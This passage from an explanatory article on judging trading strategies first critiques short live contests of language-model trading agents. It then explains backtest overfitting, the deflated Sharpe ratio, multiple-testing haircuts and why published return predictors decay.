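Every interval includes zero. Comparing the models with each other is more precise, because they held the same 15 shares and so had much of the same luck. On 10 October, when Tesla fell by more than 5% and Amazon and Nvidia by more than 4%, every model lost money. Yu and colleagues do not give the correlations between the models' returns. If the correlations were 0.9, luck alone would put the best of 21 equally skilled models about 2.7 ahead of the worst. The actual gap was 2.0, so the ranking is no evidence of a difference in skill.

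Yu and colleagues also conclude that general ability does not carry over to trading. They base this on a rank correlation of only 0.05 between the models' returns on shares and their scores on LMArena, which ranks models by human preferences. With 21 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be significant. More importantly, if the returns were mostly luck, the correlation would be close to zero even if more capable models were better traders. The same objection applies to their finding that success in one market did not predict success in the other.

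To show that the agents were not guessing, the paper recalculates their returns as if each portfolio had been held some days late. Longer delays generally lowered returns, although a two-day delay slightly raised them for shares. But all 21 models traded over the same weeks, so averaging their results does not remove the luck of that period. The formula as printed also counts fewer days for longer delays, only 18 of the 50 for a delay of 16 days. In a rising market, that would lower the return of even a portfolio that never changed.

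The best-supported claim is that the models took very different amounts of risk. On Polymarket, the annualised volatility of their portfolios ranged from 30% for Qwen2.5-72B to 167% for Qwen3-235B Thinking. If returns are normally distributed, 49 of them are enough to estimate volatility to within about 20%, and even with much fatter tails a fivefold difference is hard to attribute to chance. The paper's limitations section discusses the missing trading costs, the small choice of markets and the simple agents, but not the length of the test.

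In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) criticise another live contest, DeepFund, for lasting only 24 days, but their own results cover only about two months. They highlight an agent that traded Tesla with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, compared with 6.00 for holding the share. Over such a short period, each ratio has a standard error of about 2.5. The agent also earned less than holding the share would have, 41% against 47%, and its high ratio mostly reflects Tesla's rally.

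### The case for short live tests

Defenders of live contests can reasonably reply that a model cannot have been trained on prices that do not exist yet, and that no programming error can reveal them. More data reduces random error but not the bias from look-ahead, so fifty days of live forecasts can be better evidence than ten years of results affected by that bias.

Clean tests are also rare. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. Only six of these used live evaluation, which Zhang calls the cleanest control for look-ahead. In 51 papers, the test period was not known to come after the model's training cutoff, and 50 of those had no control for memorization. The median backtest lasted only 12 months, and 18 of the 69 papers that stated a length used six months or less.

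A short test can also reject a bad model. In a simulation of 50 rounds with about 350 forecasts per agent, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found that a forecaster that guessed at random scored seven standard errors worse than the market. The three best agents scored slightly better than the market, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, eight models traded American technology shares for two weeks in each of four competitions. They finished in profit in only six of the 32 results and lost about a third of the money overall (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The 32 results are not independent, so they are weak evidence of whether the models could pick shares. But two weeks are long enough to reveal excessive risk, and the size of the loss points to it, because an unleveraged portfolio with a volatility of 30% a year typically moves by about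 6% in that time.

The remaining weakness is that a contest cannot replay its days for a new model, as Wang points out, but it can keep running. If two models' returns have a correlation of 0.9 and their true Sharpe ratios differ by 1, an ordinary test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference after about 19 months. If the true difference is 0.3, reaching the same chance takes about 17 years.

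## Why good backtests often fail later

Live evidence builds up slowly, so investors usually choose a strategy by its backtest. They often see only the best of the many versions tried, which looks good even if none of them works. Returns can also fall after a good backtest because competitors trade on the same signal, real trades cost money, or the market changes.

### The best of many worthless strategies

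If a strategy has no skill, its true Sharpe ratio is zero, and its annual Sharpe ratio measured over y years is roughly normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√y. Over one year, such a strategy has a 99.3% chance of staying below 2.46. The chance that 100 independent ones all stay below 2.46 is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%.

For the average of the best result, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the approximation

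expected best ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here N is the number of independent strategies, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For N = 100, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and 2.68, and their weighted average is 2.53.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year | Five years | Years of data that bring it down to 1 |
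|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

Bailey and colleagues call the last column the minimum backtest length. They write that with five years of data, anyone who tries more than 45 independent versions is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1. That overstates their result, because the formula gives only the average value of the best ratio. With 45 worthless versions and five years of data, the chance that at least one reaches 1 is 44%. Cutting that chance to 5% takes 9.3 years of data.

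A trading rule can look simple even if it was chosen through a large search. The same paper simulates 1,000 days of random prices and tries 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, the loss at which to get out, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall, looking for the best monthly trading rule. The best one had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and was significant at the 1% level in a test that ignored the search. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar search, which found a rule with a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the random prices used to choose it and −0.18 on the random prices that followed.

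### When a holdout stops being a test

The usual defence is to hold back the last few years of data and test the chosen strategy on them. This works only once, because a researcher who revises the strategy after each failure and retests it on the same years is using the holdout to choose the strategy, just as they used the earlier data. A worthless strategy has a 7.9% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 1 over a two-year holdout. If the researcher tests ten independent worthless versions, the chance that at least one has a ratio above 1 is 56%.

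In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu (2013) point out that outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened. They also argue that no test on historical data is truly out-of-sample, because the researcher already knows roughly what happened. A researcher who remembers the 2008 crash may favour rules that would have sold before it, even without looking at the held-out data.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

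A backtest is overfit when its good result comes from fitting the strategy to past noise. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues measure how well the choice between versions carries over to other data:

1. Put the daily returns of all N versions side by side and cut the history into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
2. Take eight blocks and find the version with the best Sharpe ratio in them.
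3. Rank that version against all the others on the remaining eight blocks.
4. Repeat this for every way of choosing eight blocks from 16, which makes 12,870 splits.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits of the data in which the version that did best on one half ranks below the median on the other half. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if this probability exceeds 5%.

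If no version of a trading rule works, the version chosen on one half of the data has about a 50% chance of ranking in the bottom half of all versions on the other half. In the search on random prices, this probability was 55%, and the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. When the researchers added a real pattern, with higher returns in the first five days of each month, the probability fell to 13% and the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54. An investor could not have told from the two Sharpe ratios which rule was real. Even 13% is above the suggested limit of 5%, so applying that limit would have rejected a real pattern.

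Another of their simulations, also with worthless strategies, gave nearly 100%. They had shifted each series so that its return over the whole history was exactly zero, so any version that gained in one half had to lose in the other. They use a similar adjustment to argue that overfit strategies tend to lose money afterwards, rather than just earn nothing. Such losses can happen when returns tend to reverse, but without the adjustment their simulated strategies earned zero on average after selection.

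The probability can be high even when the versions are useful. If all of them are equally good, choosing between them is arbitrary and the result is again about 50%. A researcher can also lower the figure by adding versions that are bound to fail, because the chosen one then beats the median easily. The method cannot detect look-ahead or unrealistic trading costs, because they distort both halves alike.

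### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, instead correct the winner's own Sharpe ratio for the size of the search and for returns that are not normal:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)SR²/4)]

SR is the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio, T the number of returns, s their skewness (how lopsided they are) and k their kurtosis. SR₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio expected if every strategy tried were worthless. In *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), it equals the term in square brackets in the earlier formula times the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials.

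Both ratios must be per observation, so an annual ratio has to be divided by √252 when the returns are daily. The documentation for the software package fynance warns that entering an annual ratio pushes the result to nearly 1.

Suppose the best strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns, with a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10. The trials' annual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45, about what luck alone would produce. The result depends heavily on how many trials there were:

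| Independent trials | SR₀, annual | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 95% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 54% |

The 78% is the chance that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was 1.13 would have scored below 1.5, not the probability that the strategy has skill. Requiring 95% is very strict, because the winner must beat the expected best by 1.645 standard errors. If all 100 strategies are worthless and returns are normal, the best one passes about 0.15% of the time.

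### Harvey and Liu's haircuts

Investors often simply halve the Sharpe ratio of a backtest. Harvey and Liu replace this rule of thumb with a calculation. They turn the ratio into a p-value p, adjust it for N independent tests with

adjusted p = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and convert the result back into the Sharpe ratio that would have had this p-value in a single test. For the strategy above, and treating returns as normal, p is 0.0008. With 100 trials it rises to about 8%, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.79, a haircut of 47%. Their test is two-sided. A one-sided version would give about 4%, so the strategy would pass at the 5% level while falling well short of a deflated Sharpe ratio of 95%.

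They apply the method to three well-known ways of picking American shares:

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Haircut, 10 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that are cheap relative to earnings | 0.43 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Recent winners | 0.67 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Shares that move little with the market | 0.78 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

Halving every ratio is therefore too lenient on weak results and too harsh on strong ones. The last strategy's haircut is small partly because its record covers about 87 years, compared with about 50 for the other two.

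The formula limits the chance of even one false discovery. Harvey and Liu prefer a method that limits the expected share of false discoveries, since an investor with many strategies can tolerate a few that don't work. In their example, six strategies have p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Five are significant at the 5% level when tested individually. Multiplying each p-value by six leaves one significant, and their preferred method leaves four.

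Harvey and Liu's method needs only a test statistic for each strategy, whereas calculating the probability of backtest overfitting requires every version's full series of returns. The two methods also test different things. If six strategies are all good, Harvey and Liu's method can accept all six, while the probability of overfitting may be high because none is clearly the best.

### How many trials were there?

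All these corrections depend on how many strategies were tried, which outsiders seldom know. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding this number to an old fraud. An adviser emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the adviser drops those who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts. They cannot judge the adviser's record without knowing that the other 10,230 people each received a wrong one.

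Even a complete count of trials can mislead, because similar versions of a strategy produce similar results. If every pair of trials has a correlation of ρ, the expected best Sharpe ratio is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 100 trials over one year, it is 2.53 if the trials are independent, 1.79 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.80 at 0.9. At 0.5, the 100 trials have the same expected best as about 16 independent ones. The search through 8,800 monthly rules found a best Sharpe ratio of 1.27 over about four years, which is what the formula predicts for about 100 independent strategies. One search is only a rough guide, but using 8,800 in the formula would have overcorrected badly.

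Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in the trials' returns. This requires the returns of the discarded versions, so *Machine Learning*, a paper on the website of the fund manager AQR, proposes that researchers disclose them. The paper uses such a record to calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio.

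Researchers who disclose all their own trials still leave out those run by other people. A researcher who tests one idea from a published paper has run one trial, but others may have run hundreds before that idea was chosen. Harvey and Liu start from more than 300 published factors (characteristics that predict which shares will do better) and use a statistical model to allow for unpublished tests and for correlation. They admit that the number of tests is still a matter of judgement. It is therefore safer to report the result for several values of N, the number of trials, as in the table of deflated Sharpe ratios, than to rely on one.

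### Published predictors after publication

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) is the best-known study of how backtested predictors perform later. It follows 97 predictors of share returns from 80 academic papers. For each predictor, McLean and Pontiff simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

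| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| The original paper's data | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After those data, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

In a regression that allows for differences between the predictors, returns are 26% lower after the original data end and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff use the gap between these declines to separate luck from trading. The effect of luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, when few investors have read the paper. Some investors may already know of the predictor and trade on it, so luck accounts for at most 26 percentage points of the decline. The other 32 points are a minimum estimate of the effect of publication.

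Other evidence supports this reading. After publication, trading in the affected shares increased, and so did bets against the shares that each predictor rated worst. Returns also fell further for predictors that used easily traded shares. Returns were still lower after publication when the researchers allowed for a general downward trend over time. The date of publication should not matter if luck were the only cause.

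Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, give more weight to luck. They rebuilt 72 published factors and kept the 60 that had a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3 on the original data. After publication, the ratios fell by 43% on average. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in these declines. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or dependence on a few extreme observations, explained another 15%, and measures of how easily investors could trade on the factor added almost nothing.

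These results do not refute McLean and Pontiff. The effect of publication year fits both explanations, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. It could also reflect a change in the market, because a recently published factor can be tested only on recent years. Trading could also explain much of the average fall in returns without explaining any of the differences between factors, as it would if it had cut every factor's return by a third.

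Tests in other countries are hard to interpret. Across eight markets outside the United States, the factors' Sharpe ratios were on average 89% below their original American values, partly because those markets have fewer stocks, which reduces diversification and lowers the ratio. One correction for this reduces the drop to 59%, and another to 27%.

### Algorithms and strategies for sale

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, studied 888 trading algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, an online platform, each with at least six months of data from after the backtest. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest.

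The low figure is weaker evidence against backtests than it looks. If true Sharpe ratios varied between algorithms with a standard deviation of 0.5, they would explain only 11% of the variation in six-month results, because luck adds a standard deviation of 1.4 over that period. A four-year backtest without overfitting would explain about 6%. The link with the number of backtests is better evidence of overfitting, because short test periods alone would not produce it.

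Professionals' backtests have also held up poorly. Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 strategies that investment banks developed and promoted. The median strategy's performance fell by 73% once it went live.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, also found this decline in a larger study but disputes its cause. The study covered 1,726 rule-based strategies that ten financial institutions had sold to large investors. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data. With every strategy rescaled to a volatility of 10% a year, the average return fell from 4.1% in the last 12 months of the backtest (a Sharpe ratio of 0.41) to 1.0% in the first 12 months after launch (a Sharpe ratio of 0.10).

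Much of the drop depended on when the institution launched the strategy. Liu grouped strategies by type, such as those that follow trends, and measured how well each type had done in the year before a launch. Returns fell by over four percentage points more for strategies launched after the best years for their type than for those launched after the worst. The institutions may have chosen when to launch as well as which rules to use, since the backtest of a strategy launched after a good run includes that run.

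Liu found that backtests predicted almost nothing about how strategies' live returns compared with those of similar strategies. Liu concludes that backtests mostly reflect good conditions for the whole type of strategy. Part of this result may come from a change of units, because this comparison does not rescale returns to the same volatility. The data also leave out strategies that never launched, which probably overstates the decline. If institutions launch the strategies with the luckiest backtests, those strategies should fall further than the ones left out. Liu argues instead that the omission understates the decline.

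### Telling the causes apart

The timing of a decline is the most useful clue to its cause:

| Cause | When returns fall | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in selection | As soon as the data used for the choice end | Larger falls after more trials, and no effect in older data that nobody searched |
| Others trading on the signal | When they learn of it | More trading in the affected shares, and larger falls where trading is cheap |
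| Trading costs | When real trading starts | Returns before costs hold up |
| A change in the market | At a date unrelated to the choice or to publication | Similar strategies fall together, including unpublished ones |

Trading costs are the easiest cause to check, because an investor can calculate the return with and without them. They cannot explain the declines that Liu reports, since all the returns in that study are before costs. But they can eliminate the return that remains after a predictor is published. Suppose a portfolio replaces half the shares it owns and half the shares it bets against every month, and each trade costs 0.1% of the amount traded. The costs total 0.2% a month, most of the 0.264% that the average predictor earned after publication.

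A change in the market is harder to identify because each history contains only a few. It can make a model fail even if nobody searched for a lucky result, as the rise in the S&P 500's volatility did in De Raaij and Raunig's tests. Markets can also change because investors trade on a signal, in which case the two causes of failure overlap. Older data help to separate both from luck. If a predictor published in 1990 also worked in the 1950s, before anyone could have traded on the paper, luck in the original sample is a less likely explanation.

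If a strategy was only lucky, its expected return before costs was zero from the start. If it worked but other investors have begun to trade on it, some of the return may remain, because they stop when the profit no longer covers their costs and risks. McLean and Pontiff rejected the hypothesis that returns disappear entirely after publication. Liu cites a 2023 study by Jensen and co-authors in which most of 153 factors held up across 93 countries.

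### What a locked plan can prevent

Three precautions limit the role of luck in choosing a strategy. The first is a locked plan, which fixes the strategy, the test and the standard for success before the researcher sees the results. A plan without outside registration, like Upadhyay's, gives weaker protection. The second is a log of the returns of every version, including failures, which provides the data needed to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting. The third is a set of held-out data that the researcher uses only once, so that an ordinary 5% test has its stated error rate no matter how many versions came before.

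New data are better still, because nobody could have fitted the strategy to them. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on the next six months of data. Six months is a short test, however. Even over a two-year holdout, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has only a 41% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a single test would reject more than half of such strategies.

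These precautions don't stop competitors from copying a strategy, reduce its trading costs or keep the market from changing. The investor still has to include realistic costs in the backtest and keep checking the strategy after launch. Those checks are slow. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio drops from 1 to zero, an investor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about six years of live returns to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.
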